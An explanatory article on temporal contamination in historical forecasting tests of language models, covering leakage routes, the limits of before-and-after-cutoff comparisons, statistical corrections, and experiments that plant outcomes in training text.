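# Temporal Contamination in Tests of Language Models on Historical Events

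## What it means to test a model on the past

Temporal contamination is a language model's use of information from after the date at which a historical test places it. It arises when researchers ask a model to forecast an election, pick stocks or handle a crisis as if on some earlier day, but the model's training text already covers what happened next. The score then reflects both the model's skill and its memory of later events. Researchers also call this problem temporal leakage or lookahead bias.

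Tests set in the past take several forms. In a retrospective forecast, a model gives probabilities for events whose outcomes the tester already knows. A backtest runs a forecasting or trading method on old data to estimate how well it would do in the future. In a historical replay, the model takes a role in a past situation, such as a diplomatic standoff, and someone judges its decisions.

### Why testers use past events

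Instead of testing a model on past events, researchers can ask it about the real future and wait. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, call this the gold standard but find it impractical, since answers can take months or years to arrive and developers need quick feedback on new releases. Even benchmarks built from short-term questions are slow. According to *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026), a team that changes its system has to wait days or weeks to learn whether the change helped. Answers to a question that has already resolved can be scored at once. Old prediction markets, where people bet on events, also preserve the price from each past day, which Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) use in *Hindcast* as a record of what human forecasters thought with the information available that day.

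Language models seem to let testers score forecasts without waiting for events to happen. Developers usually publish a training cutoff, the date on which, by their account, the model's training text ends. An event from after that date is missing from the training text but has already happened, so the tester can score the model's forecast immediately. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) sets out this reasoning, under which a question is "clean" if its outcome became known only after the cutoff.

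Clean questions are becoming scarce. Paleka and colleagues plotted cutoffs against release dates and found the gap narrowing, and new models also replace old ones faster. With only a few months of usable events, testers have fewer questions, get noisier scores and can test only short-range forecasts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* that the most capable models tend to have the latest cutoffs and so the fewest clean questions. Comparing several models reduces the supply further, because a shared question has to postdate the latest cutoff among them. The nine models that Li and colleagues compared had cutoffs from April 2024 to January 2025, so the model with the earliest cutoff lost about nine months of events that would have been clean if it were tested alone. The shortage is one reason some testers use older events and instruct the model to disregard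 what came later.

### One question on a timeline

Ye and colleagues illustrate the problem with a yes-or-no question: will Argentina win the 2022 football World Cup? The as-of date is the past date from which the model should reason, in this case a month before the final.

| Date | In the example | Role in the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 November 2022 | The tournament is about to start | As-of date |
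| 22 November 2022 | Argentina loses to Saudi Arabia | Later information |
| 18 December 2022 | Argentina wins the final | Outcome becomes known |
| 31 December 2023 | The model's training text stops | Training cutoff |

With the cutoff shown here, the training text extends a year past the final and can include match reports and retrospectives. The question would be clean for an older model with a cutoff in September 2022, because its training text would end before the final. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) calls a question "leakage-eligible" when its outcome arrives after the as-of date but no later than the cutoff. A question can meet this definition whether or not the model absorbed anything useful.

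If a model's training cutoff is 30 November 2022, the question counts as clean because nobody had won the World Cup yet. But the training text could include Argentina's defeat by Saudi Arabia, which no forecaster knew about on 18 November. That is still temporal contamination, though here it would probably make the forecast less accurate, since Argentina went on to win.

Published cutoffs are also only approximate. Paleka and colleagues warn that text from after the cutoff can enter the training data, for instance through user-preference data that a developer collects after the main training run. Jia (2026) also found in *HindsightBench* that some models' knowledge ended as much as eight months before the published date. A model's effective cutoff is the measured date at which its knowledge of events ends.

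Most forecasting tests use the Brier score. If p is the forecast probability and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the score is (p − y)², and lower is better. Suppose a sensible forecaster on 18 November 2022 gives Argentina a 15% chance of winning the World Cup. Argentina wins, so the score is (0.15 − 1)² = 0.7225. Someone with no opinion who answers 50% gets 0.25. A model trained on text from 2023 might answer 98%, which scores 0.0004.

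On this one question, the 15% forecast scores worse than a 50% forecast, although it may have been excellent. If Argentina's chance really was 15%, a 15% forecast has an expected score of 0.15 × 0.7225 + 0.85 × 0.0225 = 0.1275, and no other forecast has a lower one. A 50% forecast always scores 0.25. Testers therefore average over many questions, but the average can conceal that a model remembered a few of the outcomes.

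Inflation is the amount by which contamination improves a score over what legitimate information would give. Suppose a model would average 0.20 without contamination, but it perfectly recalls the outcomes of ten questions in a hundred. If those ten are typical of the rest, its average improves to 0.18. A reader of the results can't tell this model from a slightly better forecaster, because nobody observes how it would have scored on those ten questions without contamination.

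### How later information gets in

Most research concerns later information held in the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) call this parametric leakage in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, and distinguish it from feature leakage, where the later information is in the material a forecaster receives as input.

A model that searches the web during the test can find documents that reveal the outcome, even if it did not learn the outcome in training. Date filters let later pages through, and *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) points out that a page may have changed since its publication date.

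The tester's choice of questions can also reveal the future, even without any search. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question that someone might have asked in 2021: will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100? A tester in 2025 can use this question because its answer is already known. The Queen would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could not have been known to be "yes" by 2025. A model that works out when the test is taking place can therefore deduce from the question's inclusion that the answer is "no".

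The facts in a briefing can carry similar traces of later events. Enron drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and Paleka and colleagues note that many data services no longer report the original figures. A tester who briefs a model on Enron as of 2000 may therefore supply numbers that no investor had at the time. Jia guarded against this in a test on monthly economic data by using archived statistics, so that each month's briefing held only what agencies had published by then. The standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot can also reveal later events. Those for Anthropic's Claude reportedly mentioned the US presidential inauguration of January 2025 while the model's stated cutoff was November 2024.

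The last way that later knowledge can affect a test is through the judge. A Brier score needs no judge because it is calculated by a formula, but in a replay of a crisis, a person or another model has to decide whether a decision was wise. A judge who knows that the decision turned out badly may mark it down for reasons that nobody could have seen at the time. This can distort the result even if the model being tested has had no exposure to later text.

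Psychologists have studied that kind of judge for half a century. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), Fischhoff gave students short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Some students read only the account. Others also read a sentence saying how the event ended, which was usually false because Fischhoff gave different groups different endings. In all 24 comparisons, students rated an ending as more likely when they had read that it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Another group was told to answer as if they did not know the ending, but their ratings still shifted by 9.2 points. In the experiment that most closely matches the judge's task, students guessed how uninformed students would answer, and their guesses were off by 8.7 points.

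Attempts to replicate this famous experiment have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the "ignore the ending" version with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran it with 431 Brazilians and found no overall difference, only a small effect of 0.12 when they pooled all comparisons. A third attempt also failed, according to FORRT's entry on *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* in a database of replications. Hindsight bias in general has much more evidence behind it than these vignettes. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reviews findings from many experimental and real-world settings, and reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect.

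The similarity to language models is suggestive but limited. Fischhoff's students leaned towards whichever ending they read, true or false, and so became worse at judging what had been predictable. A model's training text mostly reports what really happened, so leaning towards it makes the model's forecast more accurate and improves its score. Similar behaviour also doesn't show that the cause is the same.

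### Why it differs from ordinary benchmark contamination

In ordinary benchmark contamination, the training data includes material from the test, such as a mathematics problem and its published solution. Researchers can look for contamination by searching the training text for the question, and avoid it by writing new questions and keeping them private.

A model can learn the outcome of a past event from its training text without ever seeing the test question. Zhang and Stadie describe the mechanism as a common cause, in which events after the as-of date both settle the outcome and generate the news and commentary written between that date and the model's training cutoff. For example, a 2023 article about Lionel Messi's move to Miami that mentions in passing that he is a world champion is enough to reveal that Argentina won the 2022 World Cup. So even if a tester writes a new question about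 2022 today, the answer may already have leaked to any model with a 2023 cutoff. A question that was clean for last year's model may also be contaminated for this year's if the newer model has a later cutoff.

Knowledge that doesn't include the answer can also contaminate a test. Li and colleagues consider a forecast of the 2024 US presidential election made as of January 2023. Knowing that Joe Biden later withdrew would improve the forecast a good deal without revealing who won. In Jia's example, a model is asked for trading ideas as of September 2008. A general sense of the coming financial crisis could make every suggestion more pessimistic, even if the model recalls no particular price. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) warn in *ExAnte* that knowledge from after 1945 could distort the analysis in simulations of the Second World War. Searching a model's answers for facts from after the test's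 date would miss much of this contamination.

### The first direct tests

A good forecast of a past event may come from skill or from memory, and early work had to deal with this ambiguity. *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* (Sarkar and Vafa, 2024) avoided it by asking models for things that no one could have forecast. The paper wrote an outcome as Y = μ + ε, where μ is the best possible forecast from a given text and the other information available at the time, and ε is the part that this information cannot predict. A forecast that uses only this information cannot correlate with ε, so a correlation shows that later information has affected the forecast.

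Sarkar and Vafa gave Llama 2 70B, an openly available model from Meta, the openings of 1,000 company earnings calls from September to November 2019 and asked for each firm's risks in 2020. They instructed the model to consider only information up to the call. Even so, 6.8% of the answers mentioned "COVID-19", a term that did not yet exist, and 12.2% did when the instruction was removed. A pandemic or disease outbreak came up in 8.0% of answers, compared with 2.2% when they used calls from 2018 and asked about 2019. Adding "supply chain" to the search terms also showed a rise, from 19.7% to 26.6%, but this is weaker evidence because the trade disputes of 2019 had already given firms reason to worry about suppliers. Removing firms' names is not a reliable fix, since GPT-4 still identified the firm in 70% of a sample of calls with the name removed.

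Their other test used 732 US House races from 2014 to 2022. Given the names and biographies of the two leading candidates, Llama 2 picked the winner 70–80% of the time even in races decided by 0.5% to 2%, which researchers commonly treat as coin tosses. That accuracy is hard to explain without later information, which may have come from the biographies as well as the model's weights, since a biography downloaded after the vote can contain hints of who won.

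Sarkar and Vafa designed these tests to catch only flagrant cases, so a model that passes may still be contaminated. They also described a subtler source of contamination, the selection of training text. A collection of news that stops before the test date but covers only firms that survived to the present would make small firms look healthier than they were, because it omits the small firms that failed. By July 2026, Jia considered it settled that the leak exists and was asking what triggers it in a given model and where that model's knowledge ends.

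## Why scores before and after the training cutoff cannot isolate memory

The usual test for contamination compares a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff, but the result can mislead in both directions. A model can do much better on the earlier questions for reasons other than memory, and it can score about the same on both sets even when the backtest is contaminated.

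### Where the check came from

The check began with coding problems. In March 2023, Horace He reported on Twitter that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and none out of ten recent ones. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison on a larger scale in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*. They gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which both had a training cutoff of September 2021, Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023 and mathematical puzzles from the website Project Euler.

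Besides measuring the drop in scores after the cutoff, they counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public code on GitHub, as a rough measure of how much the models could have seen of it in training. For Codeforces problems from before the cutoff, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of this count went with 4.5% higher odds that GPT-4's code would pass a test. After the cutoff, the count made no difference. For Project Euler problems from before the cutoff, the same rise went with 47.8% higher odds, and neither model solved any of the 70 or so problems published later.

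This is better evidence than a drop in scores alone, because harder problems after the cutoff could explain a drop but would not easily explain why the number of copies on GitHub stopped predicting scores at the cutoff. Even so, Roberts and colleagues could not rule out another factor that affected both a model's exposure to a problem and its performance.

Researchers adopted the comparison of scores before and after the cutoff for forecasting tests, but these tests have no good equivalent of the GitHub count. Ordinary later news can reveal an outcome, so counting copies of a question doesn't measure the model's exposure to the answer. Researchers can therefore only compare by date, and scores can differ by date for reasons other than memory.

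### A drop without any memory

A model legitimately has more information about some periods than others. If its training text ends in December 2024, it can forecast an event in January 2025 from recent information, but by December 2025 that information is a year old. This advantage for events close to the cutoff is called recency, and it can make scores fall as events get further past the cutoff, even if the training text contains none of the outcomes.

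Studies differ on how strong the recency effect is. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) tested models on questions drawn from daily news and found a gradual decline in accuracy that often steepened after the cutoff. For Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, the fitted loss of accuracy rose from about 0.06% a month near its March 2023 cutoff to about 0.13% by the end of that year. Accuracy still fell over time when the models could consult retrieved articles. *FOReCAst* (2025) found no clear advantage for questions close to the cutoff, and performance often stayed flat or moved inconsistently. A tester therefore can't assume a standard recency effect and subtract it.

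Zhang and Stadie showed how badly this can distort the usual check. They tested five leading models, each on 332 to 767 questions that resolved at least 30 days after its documented cutoff, so none of the outcomes could have been in the training text. They then split each model's questions at the median resolution date and ran the check as if the earlier half might be contaminated. They scored each model by how much its Brier score improved on that of a human crowd forecasting the same questions. A positive gap between the halves meant that the model did better against the crowd on the older questions.

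Four of the five models (GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5) failed, with gaps between +0.044 and +0.061, all statistically distinguishable from zero. A tester following the standard procedure would have wrongly concluded that all four remembered outcomes that had not yet occurred when their training ended.

The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had a gap of only +0.017, but it also had the latest cutoff and so the shortest period of usable questions. When Zhang and Stadie restricted all five models to that same period, March to July 2026, the gaps ranged from +0.001 to +0.017 and none was statistically significant. GPT-5.5's gap fell from +0.061 to +0.008. The size of the gap seems to depend more on the length of the test period than on which model is tested.

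Their explanation is recency, though changes in the mix of questions over a longer period could produce some of the same pattern. The shorter test is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of −0.053 to +0.042 around GPT-5's gap of +0.001. Despite both caveats, the check is unreliable if the documented cutoffs are right, because it flagged the four failures even though memory did not cause them.

### Why more questions don't help

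A larger test would not fix this. Zhang and Stadie write the loss that a tester observes as

m = m₀ − L

where m₀ is the honest loss, meaning what the model would score using only legitimate information, and L is leakage, the reduction in loss due to memory. The inflation B is the average of L over questions that resolved before the cutoff. They assume only that memory does not raise the average loss before the cutoff, and that it has no effect after it. The honest loss can change over time in any way at all.

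After the cutoff L is zero, so the tester observes the honest loss directly. Before the cutoff the tester observes only the honest loss minus L, and both are unknown. If the average observed loss there is 0.18, the model may have an honest loss of 0.18 with no leakage, an honest loss of 0.20 with an L of 0.02, or an honest loss of 0.25 with an L of 0.07. All of these fit the same forecasts and outcomes.

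The proof generalises this by constructing every possible case. Take any fraction t between 0 and 1, and suppose that the honest loss before the cutoff was m + t(1 − m) and the leakage was t(1 − m). Subtracting the leakage from the honest loss always gives m, so the data are equally consistent with every value of t. As t goes from 0 to 1, the inflation takes every value from zero up to the average of 1 − m, which is 0.82 in the example and is the maximum because a Brier loss cannot exceed 1. Scoring another million questions would give a more precise estimate of the 0.18 but would not narrow the interval from 0 to 0.82. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu had proved a related result in 2025 without treating recency separately.

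The top of that interval is implausible, since an honest loss of 1 would mean being certain and wrong every time. A tester might reasonably assume that the model would do no worse than someone who always answers 50%, which gives a loss of 0.25. The inflation would then be between 0 and 0.07. But this assumption comes from outside the data, and the range is still larger than the gaps in the five-model demonstration.

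The theorem also implies that matching scores before and after the cutoff do not rule out memory. Without memory of the outcomes, a model might have a loss of 0.22 on older questions because its training text covers them thinly. Memory might reduce this to 0.20. If its loss after the cutoff is also 0.20, the scores match even though memory has inflated the backtest.

In *Test of Time* (2026), Terry Zhang, Gopal Dev and colleagues found no drop in scores after the cutoff when a language model had written or reworded the test questions, even though the tested models had been exposed to the underlying material. Zhang and Stadie suggest that rewording makes a model draw less on what it memorised. If so, some of these flat results reflect a real fall in how much memory inflates scores. A tester cannot tell from the scores alone whether memory was absent, unused or offset by something else.

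### How much a partial memory is worth

A model does not need to remember an outcome clearly for its score to improve a great deal. Zhang and Stadie describe the effect with a simple model in which memory pulls the forecast some share of the way, w, from the honest forecast to the true outcome:

P = (1 − w) × P_honest + w × Y

Here Y is the outcome, coded 1 or 0. With w = 0 the forecast is honest, and with w = 1 the model states the outcome with certainty. The remaining error is (1 − w) times the honest error. The Brier score squares it, so the new loss is (1 − w)² times the honest loss, b₀. The difference between the two losses is the inflation on that question:

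b₀ − (1 − w)²b₀ = b₀ × w(2 − w)

If an honest forecast gives a probability of 0.4 to an event that happened, its loss is (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. Perfect recall would reduce that loss to zero. If memory moves the forecast only halfway to the outcome, the forecast becomes 0.7 and the loss falls to 0.09. This removes 0.27 of the loss, or 75% of what perfect recall would remove.

| Share of the way to the outcome (w) | Forecast | Brier loss | Share of the full gain |
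| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

When memory pulls a forecast towards the true outcome, the first part of the shift improves a squared-error score the most, because squaring penalises large errors heavily. Even partial knowledge can therefore improve the score, such as knowing that Joe Biden withdrew from the 2024 presidential race but not who won. Zhang and Stadie call this evidence leakage, and distinguish it from answer leakage, where the model has memorised the outcome itself.

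The other factor in the formula, the honest forecast b₀, determines how much a remembered outcome can inflate the score. If the honest forecast was 0.9 and the event happened, the loss was 0.01, and even perfect recall can reduce it by no more than that. If the honest forecast was 0.1, the loss was 0.81, so the same pull can reduce it by much more. Contamination therefore inflates scores most on surprising outcomes that the training text covered well. The average rate of contamination is a poor measure of this inflation, since a model could remember hundreds of predictable outcomes and barely improve its score.

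Some value of w fits any single forecast that lies between the honest one and the outcome, so such a forecast can't disprove the formula. Testing the formula requires estimating w separately, using models with known leakage. The formula also excludes later information that misleads, such as Argentina's early defeat in the 2022 World Cup, a tournament Argentina went on to win.

The disproportionately large gain from partial memory is also specific to squared-error scores. On coding problems, where a solution passes or fails, the gain is proportional to how often the model reproduces a memorised solution. A model that would solve a problem 40% of the time without memory reaches 70% if it reproduces a memorised solution half the time, which is 30 of the 60 points it could gain from full memory.

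### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

The most direct way to measure inflation would be to retrain the same model without the later text and compare the two. Nobody can do this with a finished commercial model, so testers need another way to estimate what its loss before the cutoff would be without that text. One method, regression discontinuity, uses the cutoff itself.

The tester orders questions by resolution date, adjusts for their difficulty, for example with crowd forecasts made at the time, and estimates the loss just before and just after the cutoff. A model's legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, so recency alone would raise the loss without a sudden jump. Its memory of outcomes, however, should stop abruptly at the cutoff. If the loss rises to 0.18 just before the cutoff and is 0.21 just after it, the jump of 0.03 is the estimated leakage at that point.

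The key assumption is that nothing else changes suddenly at the cutoff. If the questions became harder that month, scores would drop even if memory played no role. The tester can repeat the analysis at dates other than the cutoff to see whether scores change suddenly there too.

The method also requires a known cutoff, and real cutoffs are often blurred. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), an audit of forecasts about cancer trials, notes that training data covers the last months before a cutoff thinly. It adds that, according to Google's Gemini documentation, the model's knowledge in some domains may end as early as January 2025. When memory tapers off like this, the jump in scores at the cutoff shrinks. It also shrinks when an outcome was practically settled before the cutoff, as in an election with decisive polls, because the model can do well on a question that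 formally resolved afterwards. A small jump is therefore poor evidence that older questions are uncontaminated.

Contamination can make the jump too large as well. A model that has memorised many outcomes, most of them "no", may lean towards "no" on every question. Zhang and Stadie call this spillover. If "yes" outcomes are more common after the cutoff, this bias lowers the model's scores there, so the jump includes that loss as well as the benefit of memory before the cutoff.

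Even a well-measured jump at the cutoff shows the inflation only for questions close to it. To estimate inflation over the whole backtest, the tester has to fit a curve to the uncontaminated losses after the cutoff and extend it backwards, which works only if the curve has the right shape. When Zhang and Stadie tried this on coding problems, the implied correction for one version of GPT-4o ranged from −0.175 to +0.102 depending on the curve and the time period.

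Using models with different cutoffs does not create a regression discontinuity either. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026), a method for filtering memory out of stock forecasts, gives each model a memorisation score and splits the models at the median. An earlier version of the paper presented this split as a discontinuity. The authors withdrew that interpretation because they had fitted the scores using the same cutoff dates, and because the median changed with each stock and date, which left no fixed boundary at which to look for a jump.

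### Comparing with a clean model

A second model whose training data contains none of the outcomes can be used to estimate how much scores would change without memory. The method, called difference-in-differences, compares the changes in the two models' scores. Suppose the tested model's loss rises from 0.18 before its cutoff to 0.21 after it, while the second model's loss on the same questions rises from 0.22 to 0.23. The increases are 0.03 and 0.01, so memory lowered the tested model's pre-cutoff loss by an estimated 0.02. The second model can be worse overall because constant differences in ability cancel out.

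Apart from any effect of memorised outcomes, the two models' performance must change in the same way over time. This is hard to achieve because the control needs an earlier cutoff than the model under test to be clean on the older questions. A model with a much earlier cutoff may have equally little information about the whole period. Its scores then stay flat, and the subtraction counts the tested model's advantage from more recent training data as memory. In one of Zhang and Stadie's audits, replacing GPT-5 as the control with the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo raised the estimate from 0.020 to 0.055, although neither figure differed clearly from zero. Conversely, a control that has memorised some of the outcomes will cancel part of the inflation it is supposed to reveal.

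Testers can check part of the assumption on questions that neither model could have seen. If one model's advantage over the other shrinks by 0.005 a month on those questions, and the questions after the cutoff resolve on average six months later than those before it, the difference in timing alone would make the model's score before the cutoff look inflated by 0.03. But this check covers only the period after both models' cutoffs, so testers still have to assume that the same trend held earlier.

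Suitable controls are also hard to find. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) examined 12 models on 11 ordinary benchmarks and found that nine of the benchmarks had no model with a cutoff before their release. A stable contamination effect appeared only in a comparison designed so that exposed and clean models overlapped in ability. *MemGuard-Alpha* notes that in financial forecasting, a model with a later cutoff usually also has a newer architecture, different training text and different instruction tuning, any of which can change its forecasts.

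The cancer-trial audit, which compared Claude with GPT-5.5, a model with an earlier cutoff, shows how such a comparison can go wrong even when the dates look favourable. Claude's lead was 0.010 on 93 trials that only Claude could have seen, and 0.237 on 43 trials that neither model could have seen. If memory explained Claude's advantage, the lead should have been larger on the first group. Zhang and Stadie take a clearly negative estimate to mean that either the control is a poor match or the later information was misleading. Here a poor match seems more likely, particularly with only 43 trials in one group. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* warns that a model that could have seen an outcome may not have done so. The result counts against memory as the source of Claude's lead, but it does not show that Claude remembered nothing.

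Some researchers now train models only on text from before a fixed date, so that these models can serve as controls with no memory of later events. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) used such controls in a study of central-bank communications and found that modern models had memorized outcomes that occurred after the controls' cutoff dates. It also compared the modern models with ChronoGPT-2024, a small model whose training text did cover the outcomes. The modern models' advantage over ChronoGPT-2024 was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so it remains unclear whether the larger models memorized more than the small one.

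### Rewording the question

When no suitable cutoff or control is available, a tester can still look for signs of partial memory by asking each question in several wordings and averaging the answers, which reduces noise from any particular phrasing. The tester then checks whether the average forecast correlates with the remaining error, Y − P.

Suppose that, without memory of the outcomes, a model would forecast 50% for every question in a set, and half of the events happen. If memory pulls each forecast halfway to the outcome, the model answers 75% for events that happened and 25% for those that did not. The remaining error, measured as outcome minus forecast, then rises with the forecast, from −25 points at 25% to +25 points at 75%. A well-calibrated forecaster would not show this pattern, because about a quarter of the events it rated at 75% would not happen.

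This assumes that the model's genuine forecasts are well calibrated, but language models tend to be overconfident. Overconfidence pushes the correlation in the opposite direction and can completely hide the effect of memory. Testers first have to correct for it using questions they know are uncontaminated. In a trial on real questions, Zhang and Stadie found a significant result with one standard correction but not with another.

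The method also can detect only partial memory, not perfect recall. A model that remembers every outcome makes no errors, so its forecasts have no errors to correlate with. Because the signal is zero both when memory is absent and when it is complete, testers cannot use its size to work out how much to subtract from the score.

### Correcting the score

If a tester can estimate the average inflation across the older questions, B, they can correct the score by adding B to a Brier score or any other loss, or subtracting it from accuracy. For example, a measured loss of 0.18 with an inflation of 0.02 becomes 0.20. The adjusted score needs a confidence interval and a statement of the assumption behind it, since a poorly matched control would shift it just as real memory would.

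A jump at the cutoff is not grounds for adjusting the score unless the tester can justify extending it to older questions, and a positive result from a rewording test never is. In these cases, Zhang and Stadie recommend reporting the finding separately and leaving the score unchanged. For each estimate that shows no significant leakage, they also report the smallest effect that the test had a good chance of detecting, about 2.8 times the standard error. With a standard error of 0.02, for example, a test would often miss an inflation of 0.05.

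## Experiments that plant the answers, and audits of released models

Researchers who train their own model can measure how much seeing the answers inflates its score by training a second copy that lacks only the answers and comparing the two scores. This comparison is impossible with a finished commercial model. Several groups have run such experiments, and Zhang and Stadie used one to judge how far to trust their audits of released models.

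### Test questions planted in pretraining

For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of language models from scratch on the same web text. In each pair, one model was trained only on that text, and the other was also trained on inserted book passages, biographies, and questions and answers from standard tests. The researchers randomly chose how many copies of each item to insert, from 0 to 256, so that heavily copied questions would not tend to be easier. In the longest training runs, the insertions made up 0.016% of the 500 billion tokens (word fragments).

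Zhang and Stadie reanalysed the published results for the pair with 8 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens. On four multiple-choice tests, they subtracted the clean twin's accuracy from the contaminated model's, then subtracted the small difference between the two on questions neither model had been trained on. One copy raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points, which is not distinguishable from zero. The gain was 7.5 points at four copies, 20.7 at 16, 38.0 at 64 and 40.3 at 256. The clean twin's accuracy varied by up to 5.1 points between the groups of questions, so the figure for four copies is also uncertain, but the gains at 16 or more copies are well above that variation.

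*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) found that the same number of copies of a test question raised accuracy more in larger models and less in models trained on more text. The paper measured the amount of text against the Chinchilla rule, which recommends about 20 tokens per parameter. With 12 copies of each question, a model of 124 million parameters gained 18 points when trained on twice the recommended amount of text, but showed no measurable gain at 15 times the recommended amount. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with a larger model trained on seven times the recommended amount, and four copies raised its accuracy by only about one point.

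| Experiment | Parameters | Training text, relative to the Chinchilla amount | Gain at 4 copies | Gain at the highest dose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bordt and colleagues | 774 million | 1× | About 15 points | About 47 points (144 copies) |
| Wei and colleagues | 8 billion | 3.7× | 7.5 points | 40 points (256 copies) |
| *Train Once, Answer All* | 1 billion | 7× | About 1 point | 19 points (144 copies) |

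The tests and models also differ between the rows, so the table alone does not isolate the effect of extra text.

Extra text helps partly because models forget. When Bordt and colleagues planted questions early and kept training on fresh text, even 144 copies of a question eventually produced no measurable gain. Wei and colleagues found that a smaller model retained nothing from insertions confined to the first quarter of training, but more than usual from insertions confined to the last quarter. In Bordt and colleagues' experiments, copies spread evenly through training had the strongest effect. News of a major event probably follows a similar pattern, since later articles keep mentioning it.

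Test questions and historical events also differ in wording. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) planted up to 3,162 copies of a set of competition mathematics problems in the training text of small models. Scores stayed near the baseline up to about 10 copies and jumped at around 100. When the researchers reworded the problems but kept the numbers, accuracy fell back to roughly zero.

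An election outcome is simpler to remember than a worked solution, and many articles state it in different words. The closest parallel in the Hubble experiments is a set of biographies that Wei and colleagues paraphrased in several ways. When the biographies were repeated many times in the training data, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the paraphrases was better at giving personal details from a name alone than one trained on identical copies. Paraphrasing test questions produced no such benefit. Memory of a historical outcome may therefore persist when the question is reworded.

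Sensitivity to contamination also varies between models. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, planted rainfall records in six models that forecast series of numbers. Five of them needed between 8 and 80 exposures to a record before their fit to it detectably improved, and the sixth showed no effect after 320. The researchers concluded that the findings of an audit of one model do not apply to another.

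### Two copies of one model, one told the outcomes

These experiments have no as-of dates, so they cannot show whether an audit would confuse memory with recency. Zhang and Stadie therefore planted outcomes in a forecasting test. They continued training two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, an openly available model from Alibaba, on the same 95 million tokens. This text mixed ordinary filler with news-style documents about questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark. All of these questions had resolved before April 2026, the artificial cutoff.

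One copy of the model received documents that stated the outcomes, and the other received matching documents in the same positions with the outcomes removed. A language model wrote the documents, and another checked that it could answer each question from the full version but not from the edited one.

Zhang and Stadie excluded questions that the original model already answered correctly with confidence, which left 988. They randomly assigned each of these 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents. Both copies gained the same recent background. Even with the outcomes removed, the documents improved the Brier score on their topics by 0.036 compared with the original model. Any further advantage for the copy that read the outcomes would be inflation.

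On questions with no documents, the two copies' losses differed by 0.003, which is consistent with no effect. One document per question lowered the loss by about 0.01, 16 documents by about 0.04, and 64 documents by 0.063. Even the largest effect is about as large as the false alarms that recency alone produced in the five-model test.

The model's forecasts moved only part of the way toward the outcomes it had read. Under the partial-recall formula, memory moved them an estimated 24% of the way after one document and 42% after 64.

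Inflation also varied with the difficulty of the question, which Zhang and Stadie measured by the squared error of the copy that had not read the outcomes. With 64 documents per question, inflation ranged from 0.010 on the easiest fifth to 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula's predictions fell within the 95% intervals for seven of the ten groups they checked (five levels of difficulty at two doses). The formula overestimated inflation on the hardest questions, where memory pulled forecasts only 16% of the way toward the outcome, compared with about half on the easier ones. Applying the average pull to every question would therefore overcorrect the hardest ones.

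Sorting questions by the comparison copy's error may exaggerate the contrast, because some questions end up in the hardest group through bad luck in its forecasts. When Zhang and Stadie grouped questions by how uncertain a human crowd had been beforehand, inflation was 0.068 for both the least uncertain third and the middle third, and 0.053 for the most uncertain third. A tester therefore cannot count on finding the worst inflation by choosing questions that looked hard in advance.

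The experiment used one base model and LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The model was trained on the planted documents at the end, when little training remained to weaken their effect. Each document might have less effect in full pretraining, but a major event can also generate far more than 64 articles. The experiment shows that training on outcomes inflates forecasting scores, but not how much a given amount of news coverage would inflate the scores of other models.

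### Why the jump was twice the true inflation

Zhang and Stadie analysed the contaminated copy as an outside auditor would, looking only for a change in its scores at the artificial cutoff. They found a jump of 0.052 within 90 days on either side. The copy that had not read the outcomes had a jump of 0.012, and a false cutoff 120 days earlier produced no significant jump. The method therefore detected the planted leakage at the right date, but the true inflation, measured by comparing the two copies question by question, averaged only 0.024.

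Part of the excess was spillover, the general lean towards "no" that a model can pick up from mostly negative outcomes. The outcome was "no" in 83% of the planted documents, and the contaminated copy's average probability of "yes" fell by nearly 0.10 even on questions after the cutoff.

The lean towards "no" did little harm before the cutoff, when only about 18% of questions resolved "yes", but more afterwards, when about 36% did. Suppose a model lowers every forecast from 25% to 15%. Its Brier loss improves by 0.04 when the answer is "no" and worsens by 0.16 when it is "yes". Its average loss therefore improves by 0.004 if 18% of answers are "yes", but worsens by 0.032 if 36% are. In the experiment, the lean worsened the average loss after the cutoff by 0.028, which made the earlier scores look better by comparison.

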